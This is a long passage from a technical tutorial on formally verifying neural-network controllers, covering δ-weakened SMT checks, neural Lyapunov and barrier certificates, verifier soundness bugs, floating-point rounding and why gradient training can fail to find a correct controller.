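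For formulas built from polynomials, exponentials and sines, the relaxed problem is NP-complete, as is finding a counterexample in a ReLU network. The companion results also cover formulas that combine "there exists" and "for all", which could allow a search over the controller's weights as well as the states.

### What the answers prove about a controller

Suppose the controller is correct if F(x) > 0 at every state x in a region. The verifier gives dReal the negated condition, that some x in the region has F(x) ≤ 0. The δ-weakening of this negated condition is that some x in the region has F(x) ≤ δ.

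If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", no state violates the condition and the candidate is correct, whatever the value of δ. If dReal returns "δ-satisfiable", it also gives a state where F is at most δ. That state is a real counterexample if F is zero or negative there, and a spurious one if F is positive.

In the running example, the controller u = −0.55x gives x⁺ = 0.95x. dReal searches for a state in [−1, 1] with |x⁺| > 1, and the weakened constraint is |x⁺| > 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, the solver may return x = 1. This counterexample is spurious because x = 1 moves to 0.95, which is above 0.9 but still inside the interval. With δ = 0.01, no state satisfies |x⁺| > 0.99, so the solver must return "unsatisfiable". The borderline controller u = −0.5x maps 1 to 1, which the requirement allows. But 1 is greater than 1 − δ for every positive δ, so the solver may reject this correct controller at any tolerance.

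The tolerance therefore weakens completeness but not soundness. dReal always accepts a candidate whose margin is greater than δ and never accepts an incorrect one. It may accept or reject a correct candidate whose margin is δ or less. Gao and colleagues suggest retrying with a smaller δ when a proof fails, which works as long as the candidate has some positive margin.

They also argue that a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation is hardly safe in practice, so rejecting it does little harm. This is convincing when F measures something physical, such as the distance to an obstacle, but less so for a certificate, where F combines a neural network with its derivatives and a change of δ has no direct physical meaning. The argument fails for stability because every Lyapunov function has zero margin at the equilibrium, however good the controller is.

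### A margin that shrinks to zero

The controller u = −1.5x moves every state to 0 in one step, so no controller could be more stable. To prove stability with V(x) = |x| as the Lyapunov function, the verifier must show that |x⁺| < |x| for all x ≠ 0.

On the box [a, a + w] with a > 0, interval arithmetic bounds x⁺ by [−1.5w, 1.5w], as before. The smallest |x| in the box is a, so the proof succeeds only if 1.5w < a. A box that starts at a must therefore end before 5a/3, and each further box multiplies the upper end of the covered range by less than 5/3. Covering [0.01, 1] takes 10 boxes, since (5/3)^9 is about 99 and the range spans a factor of 100. Covering [0.0001, 1] takes 19. Negative states require the same number of boxes.

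Getting 100 times closer to the equilibrium takes only about nine more boxes per side, so a verifier can get very close. But no finite number of boxes reaches 0, because a box that touches 0 has a = 0 and would need a negative width.

The tolerance also causes trouble near the equilibrium. dReal searches for a state with |x⁺| ≥ |x|, which it weakens to |x⁺| ≥ |x| − δ. Since x⁺ is always 0, every state with |x| ≤ δ satisfies the weakened constraint, and dReal may return it as a spurious counterexample. The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the search. If the ball's radius is greater than δ, every remaining state has a margin greater than δ, so dReal must return "unsatisfiable".

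### Neural Lyapunov Control

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, combined this remedy with a training loop, and much later work followed their method. The method learns a controller and a Lyapunov function V together for a continuous-time system. V is a network with tanh activations, because the Lyapunov conditions involve its derivative and ReLU is not differentiable at zero. The controller is almost always linear. Its weights start from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design for the system's linear approximation, because training from random controller weights rarely worked well. V's weights start at random.

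The learner minimises what the paper calls the Lyapunov risk. Writing V̇ for the rate of change of V along the closed loop, this is the average over the sampled states of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)),

plus V(0)². The first term penalises states where V is negative, the second penalises states where V rises, and the last pushes V towards zero at the equilibrium.

dReal then acts as the falsifier and looks for a state x with

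x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0).

The first constraint removes a ball of radius √ε around the equilibrium. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the loop ends and the Lyapunov conditions hold everywhere else in the region. Otherwise, the counterexample-guided loop continues.

Chang and colleagues choose δ much smaller than ε to limit spurious counterexamples. A one-dimensional example shows why δ is compared with ε rather than with the ball's radius. If dx/dt = −x and V = x², then V̇ = −2x², which equals −2ε at the edge of the ball, where x² = ε. The margin there is proportional to ε, and δ has to be smaller than that margin.

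As they note, a spurious counterexample can't make the final result wrong, since it only adds a sample to the training data. But it doesn't help the learner either, because the conditions already hold at that state, so the sample has zero loss and contributes no gradient. If dReal returns only spurious counterexamples for a correct candidate, the loop may keep running without improving it.

The experiments covered four systems. Training used ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, and a second check of each result used the smaller ε in the table.

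| System | State variables | Region of the Lyapunov function | ε in the second check | Radius of the excluded ball | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | ‖x‖ ≤ 6 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 430 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | ‖x‖ ≤ 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 610 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | plotted only | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3,000 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4,000 |

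Verification took only about 0.6% to 8% as long as learning on these problems. The proved regions of attraction, which are level sets of V inside the regions in the table, were 300% to 600% larger than those obtained with LQR. For the pendulum, the LQR region was an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1. The region from sum-of-squares programming, an older method that searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions, had diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. These comparisons are between the regions each method could prove, and an LQR controller may well stabilise the pendulum from states outside its ellipse.

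Chang and colleagues describe the excluded states as physically insignificant disturbances and state that the choice of ε and δ does not affect the stability guarantee. This holds for δ but is too strong for ε, because the proof excludes a ball that can be fairly large. If the pendulum's angle is in radians, a radius of 0.2 includes angles of up to 11 degrees. For the two-link robot, the ball used during training had a radius of 0.5, as large as the entire reported region, so that result depends entirely on the second check.

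The paper also reports slightly relaxing the conditions for the ducted fan and the balancing robots after training, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Unlike δ, this relaxation makes the proof easier, and an "unsatisfiable" result then proves only the relaxed conditions. The guarantee for these systems is therefore weaker than for the pendulum and the vehicle.

### Verifiers since dReal

Much of the later work uses the faster α,β-CROWN instead of dReal. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extended α,β-CROWN to sines and cosines and made it split more often around the equilibrium, where the margin tends to zero. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) added tight bounds on the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid, which continuous-time conditions require. dReal is still in use, and Hu and colleagues ran it with δ = 0.0001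 in 2026.

A faster verifier still has to deal with the zero margin. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, one example asks α,β-CROWN to prove

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001

instead of requiring the left-hand side to be at most zero. This tolerance also relaxes the condition itself, so boxes around the equilibrium can pass, but the proof establishes less. How much less is easy to work out. Where V(x) is above 0.00001, the term 0.1·V(x) outweighs the tolerance and V must still fall. Where V(x) is at most 0.00001, the next value is also below 0.00001. As long as trajectories stay in the verified region, they end up in a tiny level set of V and remain there, but the inequality doesn't prove that they converge to the equilibrium.

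### Inside the excluded ball

A proof that leaves out a ball around the equilibrium has a similar gap. V keeps falling outside the ball, so a trajectory that starts in a verified level set must reach the ball. It may then leave again, though V can't rise above its highest value in the ball. Within that bound, the state could circle the equilibrium forever or settle somewhere else.

In the running example, for instance, adding a constant 0.005 to the controller's output gives u = −1.5x + 0.005 and x⁺ = 0.005 from every state. The condition |x⁺| < |x| holds outside the ball |x| < 0.01, so the verifier accepts the controller. Yet the state stays at 0.005 and never reaches 0.

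One response is to prove a weaker property, such as ε-stability, which is designed for proofs that have to tolerate small numerical errors. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) expresses ε-stability as an instance of a more general form of stability. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* instead excludes a level set of V and proves that V decreases in the band around it. Trajectories that enter the excluded set then cannot leave, which a ball or a box does not guarantee.

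A local linear analysis can cover all the states that the boxes could not. Without the added constant, the controller of the running example gives x⁺ = 0·x. Checking the slope is enough here, because any closed loop x⁺ = sx with |s| < 1 converges to 0 from every state.

Hu and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear systems in continuous time. They first subtract from each network its own output at the equilibrium, so that both the controller and V are exactly zero there, which rules out constant errors like the 0.005 above. dReal checks the conditions outside a ball of radius σ. Inside it, they write the closed loop as

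dz/dt = Az + g(z),

where z is the rescaled state, A is the matrix of the linear approximation and g contains the curvature. If any eigenvalue of A has a real part that is zero or positive, they reject the candidate and go back to training. Otherwise an optimisation finds a matrix P for a second, quadratic Lyapunov function W(z) = zᵀPz. With Q = −(AᵀP + PA), it satisfies

dW/dt ≤ −(λmin(Q) − K‖z‖)·‖z‖²,

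where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue and K measures the largest effect of the curvature. Close to the equilibrium K‖z‖ is small, so W falls at every state with 0 < ‖z‖ < r, where r = λmin(Q)/K.

The two proofs still have to meet. A trajectory that enters the ball may leave it again before it settles, because the level sets of W are ellipses, not balls. Hu and colleagues therefore need an ellipse that contains the whole ball of radius σ and stays within distance r of the equilibrium. One exists if

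σ < r·√(λmin(P)/λmax(P)),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Every trajectory that reaches the ball is then inside the ellipse, where W draws it to the equilibrium.

The method was tested on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and on a magnetically levitated iron ball. For the Lorenz system, σ was 0.1 and the limit was 0.8277. For the iron ball, σ was 0.04 and the limit was 0.0617.

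One step of this argument is not proved. K depends on the largest second derivatives of the closed loop, which Hu and colleagues estimate from densely sampled points, so the true values may be higher. The samples also come only from the ball, and the ellipse extends beyond it. Because the limit on σ is inversely proportional to K, the Lorenz result would still hold if the estimate of K were eight times too low, but the iron ball result would not hold if it were about 1.5 times too low. Interval bounds on the second derivatives over the whole ellipse would remove the doubt.

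## Why random training does not weaken a proof about the final controller

An excluded ball or an estimated constant can leave a gap in a proof, but neither gap comes from training. A guarantee about the final controller holds for every training run, not just with some probability, even though training uses random numbers and two runs may end with different controllers. The argument for this has three premises.

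1. The procedure returns a candidate only if the verifier's verdict on it is "verified".
2. The verifier is sound, so every candidate with that verdict meets the specification.
3. The verdict depends on the finished weights, not on how training reached them.

The first two premises already imply that every returned controller is correct. The third explains why the randomness makes no difference. In symbols, let r stand for all the random numbers drawn during a run, and θ(r) for the weights the run returns, if it returns any. The procedure is sound if, for every r that leads to a returned θ(r),

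∀x ∈ X: φ(θ(r), x).

This is slightly stronger than a guarantee with probability 1, which would still allow exceptions with a total probability of zero.

In the small example, one run ended with u = −0.6x. The proof of its correctness takes one line: x⁺ = 0.9x, and |0.9x| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. The initial weights, the samples and the counterexamples don't appear in it. The proof would be the same if an engineer had typed in the weights by hand. Another run might end with a slope of −1.2 for positive x and −0.9 for negative x, and that controller would have its own equally short proof.

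Unlike a proof, a simulation test has a reliability that depends on how many candidates the loop tries. The faulty controller u = −0.499x has about a 37% chance of passing a test at 1,000 random states. If the loop submitted ten candidates as faulty as this one, the chance that at least one would pass is about 99%. A sound verifier never passes a faulty candidate, however many rounds the loop runs.

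### Las Vegas algorithms

A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomised algorithm whose answers are always right and only its running time is random. Quicksort with random pivots, for example, always sorts the list correctly, but some pivots make it slower. A Monte Carlo algorithm has a fixed running time but may give a wrong answer. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, for instance, accepts a composite number with a probability of at most 1/4 per round, so 20 rounds bring the risk below one in a trillion.

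A synthesis loop with a sound verifier is a Las Vegas algorithm in the looser sense of the term, which allows the algorithm to report failure. Replacing the verifier with a random simulator would make the loop a Monte Carlo algorithm with no known bound on its error.

Textbook Las Vegas algorithms that may stop without an answer usually have a bound on how often this happens. If each run fails at most half the time, the chance that 20 independent runs all fail is less than one in a million. Neural synthesis loops generally have no such bound, so random training leaves them without a guarantee of success, though it does not weaken their proofs.

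### A proof for a neural barrier certificate

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) applied this argument to continuous-time systems dx/dt = f(x) in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*. Any controller is already part of f, so the loop learns only the barrier function B, but the reasoning is the same as when it learns a controller and certificate together. The first two of their three conditions are B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set I and B(x) > 0 on the unsafe set U. The third is a continuous-time version of the step condition and requires Ḃ(x), the rate of change of B along the dynamics, to satisfy Ḃ(x) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

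The verifier negates these conditions and asks an SMT solver for a state x that satisfies

(x ∈ I and B(x) > 0) or (x ∈ U and B(x) ≤ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) > 0).

An "unsatisfiable" result from the solver proves that no state breaks any of the three conditions. Four of the eight benchmarks used dReal, and the other four used Z3, which is exact but accepts only polynomial formulas.

The learner trains on different conditions from the ones the solver checks. A random sample almost never falls exactly on the boundary B(x) = 0, so the third term of the loss covers a band of states around it. The loss also rewards samples that satisfy the first two conditions by a margin, because candidates that barely satisfied them were easy to refute. These changes affect how quickly the learner finds a good candidate, but they can't make the solver accept a bad one, because it still checks the original conditions.

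The verifier also sometimes loosens its query, which keeps the proof sound. If the solver runs out of time on the third condition, it searches instead for a state with |B(x)| < 0.05 and Ḃ(x) > 0. Every solution of the original query also solves this one, so an "unsatisfiable" result still proves the original condition. The only drawback is that some counterexamples may be spurious.

For comparison, Peruffo and colleagues generated barrier functions with SOSTOOLS, a program for sum-of-squares optimisation. It produced candidates for five of the eight benchmarks. Z3 proved one of these, refuted one and ran out of time on the other three. An optimiser's output, like a trained network, is only a candidate until a sound verifier has checked it.

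Peruffo and colleagues also ran their loop 100 times on each benchmark, with new random numbers each time, and report that it found certificates consistently. The number of rounds varied from 1 to 10 on a system that switches between two sets of dynamics, and training took between 8.1 and 21.5 seconds per round on one with exponential dynamics. Such variation is expected of a Las Vegas algorithm. They claim soundness for the method but explicitly disclaim completeness, since the loop may never find a solution.

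However, their third condition has a flaw unrelated to randomness. Take dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = x³, with initial set [−1.5, −1] and unsafe set [1, 1.5]. The first two conditions hold. B is zero only at x = 0, where Ḃ = 3x² = 0, so the third condition also holds and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Yet the state moves from −1, in the initial set, to 1, in the unsafe set, in two units of time.

The solver correctly verifies the conditions, but they don't imply safety. For smooth dynamics, an unsafe system can meet them only if the gradient of B vanishes somewhere on the boundary, as it does for x³. This is unlikely in a trained network, but the solver's check doesn't rule it out. Requiring Ḃ(x) < 0 on the boundary, as *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) does, fixes the problem. The query then uses "Ḃ(x) ≥ 0" instead of "Ḃ(x) > 0".

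Soundness therefore requires that the candidate satisfy the conditions and that the conditions imply the specification. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) make both requirements explicit in *LLM2Cert* and prove the second in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. Their barrier conditions include the strict inequality.

### A proof and a statistical guarantee

A proof covers every state, which takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) develops one method that gives proofs and another that gives statistical guarantees, so its results show the drawbacks of each. The systems it studies follow stochastic differential equations, which add continuous random noise to the dynamics. The specification requires the system to reach a goal set while avoiding an unsafe set, with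 probability at least p.

The certificate V resembles the one for noisy discrete-time systems. It is never negative, is at most 1 on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set, and its expected value decreases while the system is outside the goal and unsafe sets. The system then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so p = 0.95 requires β = 20.

The method that gives proofs divides the state space into cells. On each cell it computes an upper bound on how badly V could violate each condition, and the training loss is the weighted sum of these bounds. During training, the method splits the cells with the worst bounds and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. If the loss reaches zero, no state in any cell violates a condition. Training and verification are the same calculation here, but the argument for soundness hasn't changed, because a loss of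 zero proves that the conditions hold for the final weights, whatever the initial weights were.

The scenario method samples N random states instead. It fixes all of V except the last layer of its network, then solves a linear program for the last-layer weights and β, requiring the conditions to hold at every sampled state. With d for the number of these weights, it uses

N ≥ 2(ln(1/η) + d)/ε

samples. With confidence 1 − η, the conditions then hold everywhere except on a set that contains at most a share ε of the states, as measured by the sampling distribution.

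| | Method with proofs | Scenario method |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conditions hold | At every state | Outside a set of share at most ε, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ |
| Largest system with a given controller | 5 state variables, about 32 hours | 10 state variables, 94 seconds, ε = 0.00013 |
| Largest system with a jointly trained controller | 3 state variables, about 23 hours | None reported |

The computation the proof method needs rises steeply with dimension. On the same family of systems, it needed 607 cells for two state variables and 342,208 for five. The largest system it trained a controller for was a model of the XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft, moving from near-hover to forward flight.

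Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 1 − 10⁻⁹ adds only 13.8 to the bracket in the formula, because η appears only inside a logarithm, whereas making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples. The higher confidence protects against repeated attempts. Over 1,000 runs with fresh samples, the chance that any of the statements is false is at most one in a million.

The confidence doesn't cover the exceptional set. Kong and colleagues state that the bound on the success probability follows only if the conditions hold there too. Even a small exceptional set can affect almost every trajectory. In the small example, u = −0.499x gives x⁺ = 1.001x, which meets the one-step requirement at 99.9% of the states in the interval. But unless the state starts at 0, it moves farther from 0 at every step, so it eventually reaches the remaining 0.1% and leaves the interval. From x = 0.5, this takes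 694 steps.

The proof method returns "UNSAT" when it exhausts its computing budget, which means only that it found no certificate. This differs from an SMT solver's "unsatisfiable", which means the solver has proved that the constraints have no solution.

### Two kinds of failure

A verified controller can still fail in practice for two reasons. The verifier may be unsound, in which case the property it claims to have proved may be false. Even if the verifier is sound and the theorem is true, the theorem may apply to something other than the machine the engineer cares about.

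| Source of the failure | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the verifier | Soundness fails | Independent proof checking |
| Rounding in the verifier | Soundness fails | Outward rounding |
| Rounding in the controller | The theorem is about exact arithmetic | A margin, or fixed-point arithmetic in the proof |
| Wrong model of the plant | The theorem is about a different plant | A proof for a whole range of plants |
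| Incomplete specification | The theorem is about a different requirement | Adding the missing condition |

The first and third premises also fail if someone changes the weights after the check. Pruning the network, compressing its weights or training it a little longer produces a new candidate, which needs a new proof.

### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs, and a false "verified" is hard to notice when no other tool can find a counterexample. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created test cases with known answers. They trained 26 small classifiers to resist attack nearly everywhere but to give the wrong class at certain planted inputs. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong gradient-based attacks failed to find. Any verifier that returns "verified" in one of these cases is wrong.

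Three established verifiers have "verified" false properties: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small windows of values by their averages, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "verified" all nine false properties in one of their two modes. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. Its code was written for pooling windows that move by exactly their own width, and it gave invalid bounds without warning when they didn't. The developers have since fixed the bug. Before the fix, agreement between the two tools would have been weak evidence that a property held, because both used the faulty code.

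The verifier Marabou wrongly reported that it had verified 19 of 20 false properties of two vision transformers and all ten false properties of a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect a problem in its interaction with an external optimiser, but the exact cause is unknown. No verifier gave a false result for the fully connected ReLU networks, the type closest to many neural controllers.

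The field's annual competition adopted these tests. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance of the benchmark had a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably meant a bug. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the regular track came from this benchmark, as did 8 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties. Five of the 13 tools had no penalties.

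These counts don't measure unsoundness alone, because a missing or invalid counterexample earns the same penalty as a false proof. Agate, a new tool, had 955 penalties, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. The counts can also miss false proofs. On a set of 200 vision-transformer properties, ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, and ACT received full marks. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the scoring can't confirm this. In 2023, Marabou also reported proofs of every property in a vision-transformer benchmark, and that result later turned out to be unsound.

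A rare verifier bug matters more inside a synthesis loop than in a single check, because the loop discards every candidate the verifier rejects and stops at the first one it accepts. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate but also one in 1,000 of the incorrect ones. This verifier would score very well on a benchmark, but about half of the controllers the loop returned would be faulty. Training history is irrelevant only if the verifier is right about every candidate. Otherwise, the quality of the learner and the number of rounds affect how much the result can be trusted.

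Proof checking addresses this problem. The verifier outputs a proof, and a much smaller program checks each step. As long as the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier can prevent a proof but can't get a false one accepted. Zhou and colleagues note that such verifiers exist, but that the technique works only for the verifier it was built into. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a long-term goal.

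Cao and colleagues already use proof checking for part of their method. Their learner, a large language model, proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, one for the controller. The method splits the certificate's conditions into separate statements and accepts a candidate only if an SMT solver or Lean has proved each of them, so the safety result doesn't depend on the model's reliability.

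In one example, SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions, but the last contained a cosine over an unbounded region, and the only suitable solver timed out. A language model then wrote a proof in Lean. Its first two attempts failed, and Lean accepted the third. The model can write only the body of the proof and cannot change the theorem, and an automatic audit rejects placeholders and extra axioms.

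The method verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, including 22 whose certificates SMT solvers alone could not settle. Its guarantee depends on the SMT solvers being correct wherever Lean did not do the verification. The certificates are explicit formulas, which are usually much shorter than a neural network written out in full.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the controller

Most proofs treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Rounding can therefore cause errors in two places.

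The first is the verifier's arithmetic. If the true upper bound on x⁺ is slightly above 1 and the computer rounds it down to 1, a faulty controller passes. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the computed interval still contains the true one. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) said that research on network verification rarely discussed the issue, and showed that a specially modified network could exploit rounding errors in the verifier CROWN. By 2026, the developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, described their tool as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

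The verifier may also be correct about the real-valued network while the deployed controller computes something slightly different. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one, and prove that the first doesn't imply the second.

Szász and colleagues are mainly concerned with the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits to store, but 1 if it subtracts first. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next, so the same input can give different outputs. They built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. More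 precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because it would still be analysing the wrong function.

Those networks were designed to deceive, and rounding error is much less of a problem for an ordinary controller. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the rounding error is at most roughly n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, this bound is about 6, which is useless because the exact sum is 1. For the small controller, whose weights and inputs are all around 1, the error is below a millionth. Szász and colleagues argue that verifying deployed networks is computationally much harder than verifying theoretical ones, but a loose bound like this should be enough for many small controllers.

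The bound helps only if the controller has some margin. With u = −0.5x, the state x = 1 moves to exactly 1, and any upward error takes it out of the interval. With u = −0.55x, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.95x + e, where e is the error in u, and the state stays inside as long as |e| ≤ 0.05. The verifier can check this directly by treating e as an additional unknown. A barrier or Lyapunov function needs no such allowance, because the proof only requires that the function exists, and no machine has to run it.

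Competition organisers have the same problem with counterexamples close to the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer overrides another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the program they use to check counterexamples also rounds numbers, so results in the closest cases still depend on the software.

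Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, makes rounding errors easier to bound. Abate, Bessa and colleagues included these errors in a counterexample-guided loop in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017). Their proof covers rounding in the sensor readings, the control signals, the controller's arithmetic and the verifier's representation of the plant. It treats the controller's errors as unknown noise and handles the verifier's with interval arithmetic.

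For u = −0.55x with eight binary digits after the point, errors in the stored weight, the measured state and the product total at most about 0.01, well within the margin of 0.05. Abate, Bessa and colleagues found most of their controllers in less than 17.2 seconds. But their plants were linear, and each controller was a matrix of gains rather than a neural network.

### A wrong model of the plant

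Every proof in this field is about the dynamics f that the engineer wrote down. If the real plant behaves differently, the theorem still holds for the model but may not hold for the plant. Suppose the real system in the small example is x⁺ = 1.6x + u instead of x⁺ = 1.5x + u. The verified controller u = −0.55x then gives x⁺ = 1.05x, and the state leaves the interval.

The usual fix is to prove the result for every plant in a range. If the coefficient a could be anything from 1.4 to 1.6, the gain k must satisfy |a + k| ≤ 1 for every a in that range, which leaves gains between −2.4 and −0.6. Gains between −2.5 and −0.5 were acceptable when the coefficient was exactly 1.5, so the wider guarantee rules out only a small part of them. Verifiers can treat a as another unknown alongside the state. The conditions of Cao and colleagues, for example, can cover unknown parameters as well as states.

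The range has to come from measurements or physical knowledge, and no verifier can confirm it. Abate distinguishes uncertainty that more data can reduce, such as an imprecisely known parameter, from disturbances that no amount of data removes. The proof has to allow for those disturbances however carefully an engineer measures the plant. If the model includes a component that is known only through its inputs and outputs, an SMT solver may have no formula to work with. Sampling is then an alternative, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

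### A specification that omits something

A controller may satisfy its specification and still do harm if the specification leaves something out. Abate, Bessa and colleagues point out that a stable system isn't necessarily safe, since the state may pass through a dangerous region on its way to the equilibrium. A valid Lyapunov function doesn't rule this out unless the proof also shows that trajectories avoid that region.

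The motor's limits are also easy to omit. In the small example, u = −1.5x gives an input of −1.5 at x = 1. If the motor can deliver at most 0.4 in either direction, the state moves to 1.1 and leaves the interval, although the verifier accepted the controller. Cao and colleagues avoid this by adding a condition that the controller's output must always stay within the allowed range, so the verifier rejects any candidate that exceeds it.

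The safety theorem of Peruffo and colleagues can leave a similar gap because it applies only to trajectories that stay within X, the region where the solver checked the conditions. A trajectory that leaves X and later returns could enter the unsafe set without contradicting the theorem. Also requiring that no trajectory leaves X, as Li and colleagues do for their box, closes this gap.

Each of these omissions is easy to repair once someone notices it, but a verifier checks only the conditions it is given. Engineers who know the plant have to find the missing conditions, and simulations or trials on the real machine can help by exposing behaviour that nobody thought to rule out.

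## Why training can miss a controller that exists

A sound verifier rejects faulty controllers, but it can't produce correct ones. A synthesis procedure is incomplete if, for at least one problem, it may end without a controller even though the class it searches contains a correct one. If the procedure uses random numbers, any positive probability of this failure makes it incomplete. The procedure in the small example is incomplete because at least one in eight random starts leads to a run that never finds a correct controller, although the class contains infinitely many.

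Neural networks can approximate nearly any controller, but it doesn't follow that training will find a good one.

### What the existence theorems prove

By the universal approximation theorem, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to within any tolerance at every point. The small example needs very little accuracy. If u = −1.5x + e, the next state is x⁺ = e, so every network that stays within 1 of −1.5x is correct.

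*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar theorem for certificates. It starts from the classical result that every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a smooth Lyapunov function V. A large enough network can approximate both V and its derivatives. Away from the equilibrium, V decreases along trajectories at some minimum rate, so the output of a network close enough to V also decreases. At the equilibrium the rate of decrease is zero, so the theorem excludes an arbitrarily small neighbourhood around it.

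The paper says this theorem shows that "it is possible to train" such a network, but the proof shows only that the network exists. The theorem doesn't limit the number of neurons, so it doesn't establish that the six hidden neurons used for the Lyapunov function in all the paper's experiments are enough for a given system. The theorem also assumes a controller that already stabilises the system.

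A suitable network can exist even when no algorithm can reliably compute it. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that some networks approximately solve standard training problems, yet no randomised algorithm can compute them with probability above 1/2. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can compute perfectly loss-minimising weights for a certain shallow ReLU architecture. Both are worst-case results. A specification that leaves some margin is easier in this respect, because a whole region of weights satisfies it and training only has to reach one point in that region. In the small example that region is large, and gradient descent misses it for more ordinary reasons than uncomputability.

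### A loss that isn't convex

Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, small enough steps lead towards the lowest value from any starting point. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex.

In the small example, the weights a1 = 1, a2 = −1, w1 = −1.5 and w2 = 1.5 give the correct controller u = −1.5x. Swapping the two neurons gives a1 = −1, a2 = 1, w1 = 1.5 and w2 = −1.5, which is the same controller. Halfway between these two settings all four weights are 0, so u = 0 and the state x = 1 moves to 1.5. The loss is zero at both settings and positive at the midpoint. The gradient at the midpoint is zero, so a training run that started there would stay there.

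The outcome of training therefore depends on the randomly drawn initial weights, because gradient descent follows only the path that leads downhill from their starting point on this surface.

### One start in eight

Suppose the learner draws each of the four weights independently and uniformly from (−1, 1), takes small gradient steps, and uses the loss max(0, |x⁺| − 1), summed over the states in its data. This loss penalises a state only if its successor x⁺ lies outside [−1, 1].

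Suppose training starts with a1 = 0.5, a2 = 0.8, w1 = −0.4 and w2 = −0.5. For positive x, both ReLUs are active and u = (−0.2 − 0.4)x = −0.6x. The closed loop is then x⁺ = 0.9x, which converges to 0. For negative x, both ReLU inputs are negative, so both ReLUs output 0 and u = 0. The verifier returns the counterexample x = −1, which moves to −1.5.

The learner adds x = −1 to its data, and the loss there is 0.5. But changing w1 or w2 has no effect at this state, because each multiplies an output of 0. Changing a1 or a2 slightly has no effect either, because a1·x and a2·x stay negative. All four derivatives are zero, so the weights don't change. The learner submits the same candidate again and the verifier returns x = −1 again, so raising the iteration limit above 25 would not help.

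The same thing happens from every start with a1, a2 > 0 and w1, w2 < 0. Positive states may still produce a gradient at first, if the controller is too weak there. Each step then raises a1 and a2 and lowers w1 and w2, so all four signs stay the same and the network still outputs 0 for every negative x. If instead a1, a2 < 0 and w1, w2 > 0, the network outputs 0 for every positive x, and training fails in the same way. Each pattern fixes four independent signs and so has probability 1/16, which means that one run in eight fails for this reason.

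Training can fail from other starting weights too. While a neuron receives a gradient, each step changes its weights from (a, w) to (a − kw, w − ka) for some small positive k, which multiplies a² − w² by 1 − k². If |a| starts greater than |w|, it stays greater, and a never changes sign. A neuron therefore switches from one half of the interval to the other only if it initially pushes the state outwards and has |w| greater than |a|, which has probability 1/4.

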